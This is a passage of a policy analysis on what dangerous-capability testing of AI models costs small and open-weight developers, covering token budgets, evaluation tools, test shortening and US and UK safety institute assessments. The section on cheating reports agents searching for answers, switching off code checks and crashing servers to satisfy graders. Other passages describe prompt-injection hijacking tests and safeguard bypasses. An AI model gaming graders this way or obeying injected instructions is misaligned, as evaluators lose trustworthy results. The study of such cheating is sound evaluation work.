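About 8% of AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks required a limit of at least 10 million tokens to solve. No model given fewer than 30 million tokens broke into an older simulated network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

The longer a task takes a person, the more tokens an agent needs. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person one minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long one. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and the tester records a failure when the model has only run out of tokens.

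The token limit used in a test could change a regulator's decision. AISI estimates how long a cybersecurity task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. For the best models, the estimate was roughly 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. If a law required strong safeguards for models that reach 8 hours, the same model would be exempt under the cheaper test but not under the more expensive one.

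Running each of AISI's 71 narrow cybersecurity tasks five times would use at most 0.9 billion tokens under the lower limit and 17.8 billion under the higher one. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, the maximum cost would be about $900 under the lower limit and $17,800 under the higher one. The actual gap would be smaller because a run ends when the model succeeds.

A larger budget does not always help. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within the usual limit. Kapoor and colleagues found that telling a model to reason harder lowered its accuracy in most of their comparisons, although that is different from giving it more chances to test and correct its work. Low limits can also be useful. AISI set a cap of 2.5 million tokens in earlier work, partly because success rates without it were too high to calculate how long a task a model could manage.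 McFadyen and colleagues add that low budgets show what attackers with little money could do.

Even so, a small developer that tests on a small budget may report in good faith that its model is safe when it isn't. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) notes that cheap tests could distort release decisions. The danger is greatest with open weights, because computing gets cheaper after the release and nobody can withdraw the model. AISI is trying to predict the results of expensive tests from cheaper ones, which would help small developers a lot if it works. Until then, a public scheme that paid only for low-budget tests would give false reassurance.

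### What a fully equipped US center would cost

IFP estimates that the US government's testing center, which IFP still calls CAISI, would need at least $84 million a year to do everything the Trump administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it. IFP estimated how many staff each assignment would require, after talking to people at leading evaluation organizations and comparing its figures with staffing at institutes such as AISI.

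IFP published the first four lines below and the total. The other amounts follow from its percentages, and the staff numbers from its figure of about $350,000 per person.

| Line | $ million a year | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | 3.5 | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | 24.6 | 70 |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | 13.7 | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards, work with industry | 10.2 | 29 |
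| Leadership and support staff | about 12.7 | 36 |
| Overhead (10% of staff costs) | about 6.5 | |
| Contracts and grants (10% of staff costs plus overhead) | about 7.1 | |
| Computing power (8% of the same base) | about 5.7 | |
| **Total** | **84** | **184** |

The split among the last four lines is approximate. It implies about one leader or support worker for every four other staff, whereas IFP cites one for every six to ten. IFP also uses a single salary for everyone, which it says overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers.

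More than three-quarters of the money goes to staff. Developing evaluations takes 70 people, nearly twice as many as monitoring and running them, though IFP expects to move those 70 to other work once the first tests exist. It assumes that a finished test can run for many years before it needs a major update. That looks optimistic, because OpenAI's models solved the Zero Energy test the first time AISI used it on them. A center that had to replace its hardest tests every year could not move the people who develop them.

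IFP also priced a limited version at $26 million a year. It would run basic evaluations for the most serious risks but have little capacity to work with industry, and so presumably little capacity to help small developers.

The budget lines for developing and running evaluations come to about $50 million a year, including their share of overhead, contracts and computing power. If the center tested 50 models a year, again an invented number, the average cost would be $1 million per model. Testing one more would cost much less, because the tests would already exist.

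### Testing costs against training costs

The published prices allow a rough estimate of R for one model. Suppose the developer gets the tests for free and runs these:

- AISI's narrow cybersecurity tasks with the high token limit, at $17,800
- 300 attempts at a network like Zero Energy, at $50,000
- eight PaperBench evaluations, at $76,000

Suppose also that four specialists spend three months on elicitation, reading and reporting, at IFP's rate of $350,000 a year each. Staff would then cost $350,000 and computing about $144,000, for a total of roughly half a million dollars. This excludes biology and safeguard tests, so a full evaluation could well reach the $1.5 million assumed in the entry model.

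| Developer | Spending on the model | $0.5 million of testing compared with that |
|---|---|---|
| Trains up to California's threshold | $140 million of computing | 0.4% |
| Trains up to the EU's threshold | $14 million of computing | 3.6% |
| The small firm in the entry model | $6 million of development | 8% |
| A university group adapting an open-weight model | $5,000 of computing | 100 times as much |

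Testing a frontier model costs little compared with training it. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* calls testing a "rounding error" for models that cost $50 million to $100 million to train. This weakens premise 1 of the entry-barrier objection (that testing a frontier model is costly) for any startup that could afford to train one.

For a group that adapts someone else's model, testing can cost more than development. A single PaperBench evaluation costs more than an entire $5,000 adaptation project. Developers of small models may also want to test them many times during training. The Pythia project released 154 intermediate versions of each of its 16 models, and running a standard set of tests on every version could cost more than the training did.

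Most such groups should not need the full process. If the original developer fine-tuned its model during elicitation, as OpenAI's framework recommends for open weights, its tests cover some of what others could do with the model. Later groups could rely on those results and test only what they changed. A group that improves the model's chat style would need to test little, while one that trains it on virology data would need to test a lot. This requires no new test suite, but the original developer has to publish its results in enough detail for others to use.

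Computing power makes up less than a third of the half-million-dollar bill, so a public scheme that provided only computing credits would not cover most of it. The rest is skilled labor, which may be hard to find even with enough funding. METR concluded from the biology trial that the main obstacle to running more such trials is a shortage of talented people, especially in operations, rather than money.

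## How much of the bill do open benchmarks and tools remove?

Open benchmarks and free software remove most of B, the cost of building tests, when the tests are safe to publish. They remove much less of R, the cost of running a test. Inspect, the testing software that AISI gives away, is a clear example.

### Testing a model with Inspect

Suppose a five-person startup has fine-tuned an open-weight model to help companies defend their networks, and wants to know whether the model has also become better at breaking into them. The startup can use and modify Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing tool, for free because it has an MIT license, according to the package page for *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026). The startup then has five things to do.

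1. **Choose a task set.** The documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* lists more than 200 ready-made evaluations. The startup picks one in which the model must search a Linux machine for a secret string of text. The tasks and code are free. The startup still has to know whether these tasks resemble the attacks it worries about, and what score should worry it.
2. **Connect the model.** Inspect works with over 20 commercial model providers, and with free programs that run a model on the developer's own machines. Connecting takes a few lines of setup, but the startup pays the provider by the token or rents chips. It also needs a sandbox, a sealed environment for any code the model writes. Inspect supports several, and somebody competent has to make sure the seal holds.
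3. **Run the test.** One command starts it. The startup can try 50 problems first to catch mistakes cheaply, and can cap messages, tokens, time or spending. The tutorial's example stops the model after 30 messages, which suits a demonstration but may be too few for a real test. Inspect makes such settings easy to change, but the startup still has to do the elicitation itself.
4. **Score the answers.** Here a program just checks whether the answer contains the secret string. Free-text answers need a grader, usually another model. By default, Inspect has the model under test grade itself, which is a poor choice for a weak model, and a stronger grader costs money.
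5. **Read the logs.** Inspect includes a free viewer and tools for scanning transcripts, but people have to judge what they find.

Reading the transcripts (the fifth step) can cost more than running the tests (the third). Running AISI's 71 narrow cybersecurity tasks five times each produces 355 transcripts. If each takes 20 minutes to read (a guess), reading them all takes about 118 hours and costs roughly $21,000 at IFP's staff rate. The computing for those runs would cost at most $17,800 under the higher token limit. CAISI found that reading every transcript by hand can take prohibitively long and that spot checks may miss rare behavior such as cheating. It recommends searching the transcripts with AI tools first, which would help a small team more than a large one.

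### Other shared tests

Singapore's Project Moonshot is another free toolkit. It combines benchmarks with red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, grades chatbots on their answers to prompts in twelve hazard categories, such as violent crime and self-harm. It mostly tests safeguards, which users can remove from a model with open weights, so it is more useful to a startup selling a chatbot than to a project releasing open weights.

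DualChem is closer to frontier testing. Scale AI, a company that sells data and testing services, built it with advice from CAISSI and other government experts. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either legitimate research or harm. Scale tested more than 30 models, which answered about 50% correctly on average and about 67% at best. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry improved from about 32% to about 48% with a model's help. Models often identified a question as risky but still answered it.

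A small developer can learn from those results but cannot download the test. Scale's policy chief, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026) that the company holds the data back because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. He is right about overfitting, though Scale has a commercial interest in governments wanting private tests, and Fenkell offered to build more of them. Public cooperation has therefore produced a test that a small developer can take only if Scale or the government runs it.

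### Why static tests shrink so well

Free tests still cost money to run, so researchers have looked for ways to run only part of each test. They have had the most success with static benchmarks, in which a model answers fixed questions and takes no actions.

The best-known case is HELM, a large collection of language tests that Stanford researchers released in 2022. A full run used about 65,000 questions in 16 subject groups and could cost more than $10,000 for one model. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) repeatedly drew smaller random sets of questions from the published results of 37 models and checked how much the rankings changed. A tenth of the questions gave nearly the same ranking as the full set.

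Researchers designed a procedure that gives every model a short test and tests further only those that rank near the top. It cut computing by a factor of 100 to 200, with minor changes to the ranking. Dropping whole subjects was a bad way to reduce computing, because a different choice of subjects could put a different model first. Even the full test could not reliably separate the top two models. Stanford has since added the short version to HELM's free software, as CRFM's *Efficient Benchmarking* explains.

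Short tests work because questions overlap. A model that solves one algebra problem will probably solve a similar one, so the second result adds little. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, use this overlap directly. Their method needs question-by-question results from about 30 earlier models and has two stages:

- **Selection.** The program first picks the question whose results carry the most information about the total score. It then adds questions one at a time, choosing each by its information about the total divided by its average overlap with the questions already picked.
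- **Prediction.** A regression, fitted to the earlier models, converts a new model's answers on the chosen questions into an estimate of its full score.

Using 5% of the questions, this method predicted scores on the full benchmark more accurately than earlier methods did. It performed poorly when there were very few earlier models to learn from.

### Why agent tests do not

Agent tests have shrunk by a factor of only 2 to 3.5, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*. Static tests have thousands of tasks, but agent tests have only dozens or hundreds, so they contain less repetition to cut. Each agent task is also a long run whose result depends partly on luck and partly on the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and memory. A subset of tasks that gives accurate results with old scaffolds may give misleading results with a new one.

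*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* shortens benchmarks by keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, which cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70%. The very easy and very hard tasks are dropped because they reveal little about an agent's ability. According to the theory of school examinations, if an agent has probability p of solving a task, the information gained from the result is proportional to p(1 − p). That is 0.25 for a task with a 50% chance of success and about 0.01 for one with a 1% chance.

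The typical saving was about $450 per agent across six benchmarks. This would help a volunteer project, but it is less than a thousandth of the half million dollars estimated above for a serious frontier test.

### Rankings and danger thresholds

A ranking is enough for a customer choosing between two products, but a regulator needs to know whether a model exceeds a danger threshold. A ranking doesn't show this, because even the least dangerous of ten models may exceed it.

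The short agent tests are much worse at predicting full scores than at ranking agents. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* measured how much of the variation in full scores the short tests could predict. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the share was 90% when one agent was left out at a time, 65% when the agents used an unfamiliar scaffold, and 54% when a random fifth of the agents was left out. Ranking accuracy fell very little, and even with unfamiliar scaffolds the short tests put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. According to the paper, the method is inappropriate for absolute claims about capability.

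The method creates another problem for safety testing because it deliberately drops the hardest tasks. Suppose a test has 50 medium tasks and 50 that almost no model can solve. Models A and B each solve 25 of the medium tasks, but B also solves five of the hard ones. They get the same score on the short test, although B may be the first model able to carry out a serious attack.

Bowyer and colleagues' method predicts scores, which is closer to what a regulator wants. But the regression assumes that a new model's strengths follow the pattern of older ones, and a small developer's specialized model may not. A model trained on virology data, for example, could be mediocre at most questions but excellent at the few that matter. A short test is therefore best used as a screen. If the threshold is 20%, a developer whose model has an estimated score of 3% can probably stop there, provided the model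 has no such specialty, but one with an estimate of 15% should pay for the full test.

Even a full score needs a baseline. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* argues that a dangerous-capability test should measure the risk a model adds beyond the tools an attacker already has. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) used criteria fixed in advance to compare people who had an AI model with people who had only public tools, across four kinds of weapon. On one measure, the model's instructions reached expert level for all four, but experts' grades confirmed a material advantage over public tools for only one. A developer relying on the first measure would have flagged all four. Free benchmarks can supply that first measure, but testing for an advantage over public tools requires human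 volunteers and expert graders.

### Reusing other people's results

Developers also save money when they don't have to repeat a test that someone else has run. They often have to repeat tests now because most evaluators publish a single score without releasing the record of how they got it.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a common format for these records and a public database of them. Converters translate logs from Inspect and two other popular testing programs, so a developer that has used Inspect can contribute with little extra work. By May 2026 the database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Batzner and colleagues conservatively estimate that rerunning those tests would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Kapoor and colleagues have also published all the logs from their agent tests.

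The startup in the example could halve its number of runs by comparing its version with a published log for the open-weight model it started from. It could rerun a few of the logged tasks to check that it had set up the software correctly. It could also use a shortened agent test without paying for the full runs of five to ten other agents needed to decide which tasks to keep.

*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that using each expensive run twice would save more than all methods of shortening tests combined. The article gives no calculation, but the claim is plausible because shortening works worst on the most expensive tests.

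The database has gaps where a small developer would most want data. Five companies made 23 of the 24 systems that evaluators test most often, and OpenAI's GPT models dominate. About 98% of the entries do not record which service or machine ran the model, although the same weights can score differently depending on where they run. Scores also depend on the testing software. Meta's LLaMA 65B has two published scores on the same knowledge test, 63.7 and 48.8, because the evaluators used different programs.

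Batzner and colleagues also reran some of HELM's tests and found that, in one set of official records, a model's answers were blank and scored zero. Their own run produced real answers and low but non-zero scores. On a dangerous-capability test, a technical fault like that would look like evidence of safety, and readers would need the full log to spot it.

### Leaks, cheating and wrong answer keys

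Publishing tests and logs has a drawback, because the next generation of models trains on text from the internet, including the answers. How much this matters depends on the test. A model that has memorized the answers to a capability test looks more dangerous than it is, so the usual result is a false alarm. On a test of safeguards, a model can look safer than it is, because its developer can train it, deliberately or by accident, to refuse the published prompts. The model may still help anyone who phrases the request differently.

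Agents can also look up answers during the test, as Kapoor and colleagues found. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, which Hamin and Edelman wrote for CAISI, describes a search of the center's old transcripts for two kinds of cheating: "solution contamination", in which the model gets hold of the answer, and "grader gaming", in which it satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. The table gives lower bounds on the share of logs in which cheating produced a successful result.

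| Benchmark | What the models did | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Searched the internet for answers | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Switched off the checks in the code | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known security flaws) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the flaw | 4.8% |

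Most of these rates are too low to change a decision, but the last one could. If a model truly succeeded in 16% of runs and cheated to pass another 4.8%, its score would be 20.8%, above a 20% threshold. A startup might then pay for a full evaluation that reading the logs would have shown to be unnecessary.

Hamin and Edelman recommend closing loopholes in the tasks, stating the rules clearly in the prompt and reviewing transcripts. A public body can close a loophole once for everybody, but somebody has to review the transcripts again for every model.

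Wrong answer keys are more worrying for safety, because they can make a model look weaker than it is. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts audited six physics benchmarks and found flaws in all of them. In many cases the model was right and the official solution was wrong. On the corrected questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than 90% of every set within four attempts, so the benchmarks have little room left to measure improvement. If a dangerous-capability test had similar errors, models could exceed the safety threshold without anyone noticing. A free benchmark therefore needs a budget for experts to correct it and eventually replace it, which makes B a recurring cost.

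Some tests should never be free to download. These include benchmarks built on unpublished software flaws, like the one EquiStamp priced, and tests of weapons knowledge, whose scoring guides give correct answers to dangerous questions. Whoever holds such a test has to restrict access to it, as the US government does with a classified benchmark.

### A public practice set and a private official set

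One compromise is to split a test into a practice set, which developers can download and run as often as they like, and an official set, which a trusted body keeps and runs when the model is ready. MLCommons does this with AILuminate. The practice set lets a small developer get its software working and fix obvious failures before the official test. The official set is much harder to memorize, and if a model does far better on the practice set than on the official one, it was probably trained on the practice questions.

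This arrangement suits open-weight developers particularly well. The tester can download the model and run it on its own sealed computers, so the official questions never leave those computers. If a company offers its model only through its own servers, the tester has to send the official questions to those servers and trust the company not to keep them.

Splitting a test also makes it less precise. If a model's true success rate is 20%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points on a test of 600 separate questions and about 2.3 on an official set of 300. Writing more questions fixes this but adds to B. The tester must also limit official attempts, since a developer that can resubmit indefinitely will learn from its scores which changes improve its results on the hidden questions.

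The most serious objection to a secret test is that outsiders cannot check it. Experts found the physics errors because they could examine the questions and answers. A startup that fails a private test cannot tell whether its model is dangerous or the answer key is wrong, and it cannot see whether larger companies shaped the questions. At a minimum, independent experts should have access to the official set, and a developer that fails should be able to ask them to review its result.

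With those protections, the split is better than a fully open or fully secret test for safeguards and most cybersecurity work. For biology and chemistry, the practice set would have to be harmless questions in the same format, which would help a developer debug its setup but reveal little about how dangerous its model is.

The split between tests that are safe to publish and tests that must stay private can decide whether the small firm in the entry model, which has a margin of $3 million, enters the market. If every test is safe to publish, and open tools remove 90% of B and none of R, the duty costs $0.2 million + $1.5 million + $1 million = $2.7 million, and the firm narrowly enters. If half of B goes on tests that must stay private, and the firm has to build its own versions, it still pays $1.1 million of B. The duty then costs $3.6 million, and the firm stays out. If a public body runs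 the private tests for the firm, and so takes over half of R as well, the cost falls to $1.85 million and the firm enters comfortably.

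## What have safety institutes done for small and open-source developers?

Two public bodies, AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States, already know how to run private tests, but neither advertises one that a small developer can apply for. They have tested models from the largest AI companies before release. They have also tested open-weight models, but on their own initiative and usually after anyone could download them. Small developers have gained mostly from the institutes' free tools and from published test results for models they build on.

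Most of the work described here appeared under CAISSI's older name, CAISI.

### Money, staff and access

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). AISI says it receives £66 million a year. It also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing power, which it shares with other users.

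| | AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | £66 million | $10 million |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams | About 28 people at IFP's rate of $350,000 each, if the whole budget went on staff |
| Access before release | Leading AI models | Agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI |
| Evaluations | Published results for four models in its first year, plus several tests before release | More than 40 by May 2026 |
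| Publication | Test results, research and free software | In 2026, assessments of Chinese open-weight models, plus guidance on testing |

Britain therefore already spends roughly the $84 million a year that IFP thinks a fully equipped American center would need.

CAISSI could not serve many small developers on its present budget. If a serious evaluation costs half a million dollars, as estimated above, an annual budget of $10 million would pay for 20 and leave nothing for writing new tests. Any such center has to choose which models to test, and both institutes choose the most capable.

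### Whose models do they test before release?

In May 2026 CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave it access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). None of these five companies is a small developer. They often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and some of CAISI's 40 evaluations covered models that were still unreleased in May.

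In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of its first year, AISI explained how it chose which systems to test. It looked for systems likely to match or beat the best existing models, and suggested training compute as a rough guide. It admitted that this could miss other systems that pose a risk. The policy makes sense for an institute whose job is to inform the government about the frontier, but it gives the institute no reason to test a startup's mid-ranking model, even if the startup badly needs a test.

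An AISI test might not have helped that startup meet a legal duty anyway. AISI wrote in the same account that the science was too immature for its tests to certify a model as safe.

CAISI's announcement does not bar small developers from asking for a test. The center describes itself as the industry's main contact in the US government for testing, without limiting this to large companies. NIST, its parent institute, reports that CAISI has also signed a research agreement with a nonprofit, OpenMined. So a small organization can get some kind of agreement, but no small developer appears among the partners for testing before release.

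### Four open-weight models in 2026

An institute doesn't need an agreement to test an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights. CAISI assessed DeepSeek's models and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking this way in 2025, and four more models in 2026.

| Model | Developer | Release | Published assessment | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April | May 1 | About eight months behind the best US models overall |
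| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | June 16 | July 17 | Cyber abilities like those of a leading US model from February |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 16, weights due by July 27 | July 23, jointly with AISI | Better at hacking than GLM-5.2, well behind the best US models |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | August 14, weights two weeks later | September 17 | The most cyber-capable open-weight model so far |

The eight-month figure comes from Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, and the verdict on GLM-5.3 comes from *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026).

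All four models come from Chinese companies. CAISI has published no comparable assessment of a model from an American university group, a volunteer project or a small American startup.

Kimi K3 is the only one of the four models whose developer could have used the published result before releasing the weights. The model was already available through hosted services, and the institutes published four days before the weights were due. But testing early limited the assessment. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the way the model was hosted restricted the institutes to a few cyber tests. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on a single benchmark, so it is less certain than their estimates for other models.

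Even those few tests were informative. Kimi K3 fully broke into a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. On average it reached step 17 of 32, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, it never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run arbitrary code on the target. The best models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. A developer that learned this a few days before release would have had grounds to go ahead, or to delay and fix the safeguards, which did not stop the model from attempting attacks.

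### How CAISI tested GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI finished its assessment 22 days later, on July 8, and published it on July 17, according to CAISI (2026). Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two private security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, had evaluated the model sooner, by June 25.

The full report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), describes how CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's service. To check its setup, CAISI reproduced two scores that Z.ai had published. It also used Z.ai's recommended settings, including a prompt for mathematics questions. Scores fell by 5% to 10% without that prompt, so a tester who missed it would have underrated the model.

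CAISI then ran three kinds of test:

- **Capability.** Nine benchmarks covered hacking, software, science and mathematics. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for its Mythos Preview.
- **Hijacking.** CAISI hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents that the model had to read while doing office work. None of the publicly available attacks took control of it.
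- **Safeguards.** GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests. But when CAISI gave it ten exploit-building tasks without an openly malicious purpose, it refused none of them. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

CAISI compared models given different tests by using a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. On its scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so if one model has a 50% chance, a model 400 points higher has about a 91% chance. GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025 in overall ability, and Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 in hacking.

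CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with the built-in refusals removed, though it notes that anyone running the open-weight model privately can remove them. It also does not report fine-tuning the model to bring out dangerous abilities, as OpenAI's safety framework recommends before a release of weights. The assessment's results are therefore a lower bound on what a determined user could get from the model.

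AISI reached a similar conclusion that month. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with older closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. On 70 narrow hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months earlier. On the simulated company network, it matched a model nearly seven months older. For most of 2025, the gap between open and closed models was six to ten months.

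AISI limited each attempt at the narrow tasks to 2.5 million tokens, which is low enough to hide some abilities. It repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens and a larger set of tasks, and each open model still matched the same closed one. However, AISI did no special elicitation and thinks it probably underestimated the open models slightly.

Agreement between the two institutes makes the finding more believable. But British and American taxpayers both paid for hacking tests of the same model within weeks of each other, while models from small developers went untested.

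### Did the tests save developers any money?

Safety institutes did not save Z.ai any money it was required to spend. No American law required it to test GLM-5.2 for hacking ability, and it had published no results of its own on hacking, hijacking or safeguards. CAISI provided results on all three for free, but published them a month after the release, too late to affect it.

Z.ai is also an odd example of a small developer. CAISI reports that it had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and was worth $65 billion on the Hong Kong stock exchange in July 2026. Half a million dollars of testing would have cost it about 0.5% of its revenue. (It would still have been exempt from the duties that California reserves for *large* frontier developers.)

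Z.ai paid for its own safety work on GLM-5.3. It delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai planned to restrict the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. CAISI published its assessment on September 17, about three weeks after the weights were due.

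An outside test during the delay might have been useful. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, later used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in that result. A neutral tester could have checked the safeguards in August, when Z.ai could still hold back the weights.

The small developers who gained most were probably the ones building on these models. The startup described earlier fine-tuned an open-weight model to defend company networks. If it had started from GLM-5.2, it could have read in CAISI's report that the original model solved 39.3% of a difficult set of security puzzles. CAISI has published that set, so the startup could have run it on its own version to see whether fine-tuning had made the model a better attacker. Eight of the nine capability benchmarks in the assessment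 are public, and CAISI developed four of those eight.

The startup could also use the hijacking results to decide whether to let the model read customers' email. But it could not repeat that test on its own version, because CAISI keeps its hijacking benchmark and safeguard tests private. In the entry model's terms, the government had paid part of B and a little of R for this startup.

Anyone using the published scores would also need to treat them with care. The joint report on Kimi K3 gave GLM-5.2 24% on ExploitBench, less than a week after CAISI had published a score of 21.4%. A difference of that size doesn't affect a ranking much, but it could put a model on the other side of a legal threshold.

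Small developers can't run AISI's hardest tests because they lack the simulated network and people who know how to use it, both of which the institutes already have. Computing power isn't the obstacle. AISI estimates that one long run on the network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for the older closed models. Ten runs with GLM-5.2 would cost $460.

The institutes built these tests for other purposes, though. AISI meant its comparison to show policymakers and security teams how long they have before today's best hacking abilities reach models without the same safeguards. CAISI also uses its tests to compare national industries. In its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, CAISI ranked the models against American ones on cost and adoption as well as security, and warned that their use was spreading fast around the world. A government may have good reasons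 to want that information, but most of it would not help a small developer decide whether to release a model.

### The executive order of June 2026

The US government came closer to offering a test on request in 2026. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, consults other officials and then decides which models are above the threshold for "covered frontier models".

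Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". If a foreign institute counts as a trusted partner, AISI would have to wait until the American agencies had finished. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a licensing system.

One provision lets developers ask the government whether a model still under development meets the threshold, which could help small developers a lot. A startup could learn for free whether its model was dangerous enough to be covered. This is a publicly funded version of the cheap screening test proposed above for laws based on capability.

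But the benchmark is secret, so a startup could not practice on it or check a surprising result, and the government shares its assessments only "as appropriate". The test covers only hacking, so a developer worried about biological risks would need another test. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear what resources the benchmarking work will have. A screening service open to every developer would need far more staff than one for five companies.

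The order led to a review framework, which the White House finished in August but did not share with most small developers. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it. Startups will get little use out of free testing if they cannot find out how to apply for it.

In early August the government planned to exempt open-weight models. By August 13, however, the White House was reportedly preparing to include them once they reached frontier-level abilities, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026).

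The exemption would have saved small developers nothing, because participation was voluntary, and it would have denied them a free test. Including the models is better for safety, but it still leaves out most volunteer projects and university groups, whose models are well below the frontier, unless they can use the procedure to confirm that.

Some small firms may not want the test even if it is free. The Congressional Research Service notes that participating companies could face more probing questions about a model's design and training data, and that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. A startup with a single product might fail after a suspension that a large company can survive, so its managers could reasonably prefer not to show the government a result that might lead to one.

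### Did CAISI stop publishing?

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. On June 26, US Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. He asked them to let the center publish as much as possible, arguing that open findings help other researchers and developers (Senator Budd's office, 2026).

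CAISI published its assessments of GLM-5.2 on July 17, Kimi K3 on July 23 and GLM-5.3 on September 17. In August, members of Congress were asking why the center had stopped publishing its safety reports, according to ABC News.

These accounts are consistent if the halt applied to tests of American companies' models but still allowed reports on Chinese ones. NIST's list of the center's publications supports this reading, since every model assessment the center published in 2026 was of a Chinese model. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI had never required public reports on their models, so there was little public reporting on them to halt. One weakness of this reading is that the GLM-5.2 report gave scores for three American models by name, so any ban on American results was not complete.

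The White House may instead have ordered a full halt and then relaxed it after complaints such as Budd's. That would explain the gap between the DeepSeek assessment in May and the GLM-5.2 assessment in July, though CAISI may have had nothing ready. The first explanation seems more likely to me than a full reversal, since Congress kept asking questions after publication resumed.

By November 8, ABC News was again reporting that the center had stopped publishing its research. NIST's list shows no model assessment newer than September's, but it does include two later documents. One covers responding to incidents during training and testing, and the other is a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task. The public can comment on the draft until February 22, 2027. So the center still publishes methods, which small developers can use.

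### Leaders, independence and the risk for a small firm

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. ABC News reports that the government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now acting director. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its own offices.

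Critics fear that the White House could soften the center's findings to please the technology industry. That would be worse for small developers, which have less access to the White House than large companies do. Others think a closer relationship could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen if a better-funded center tested more models but its political superiors decided which results the public saw.

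A small firm has to decide whether to develop a model long before it knows what the center will look like on the day of the test. The entry model shows how much this matters. With the public subsidy, the small firm expects to gain $1.05 million. Without it, the firm loses $1.5 million. Let q be the chance that the promised subsidy is still there when the model is ready. The firm should start only if

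1.05q − 1.5(1 − q) > 0

which means that q must be above 59%. That assumes the firm could find the cash to pay for the tests itself if the government let it down. If it could not, it would have to abandon the model and lose the $6 million it had spent on development. Then q would have to be above 85%.

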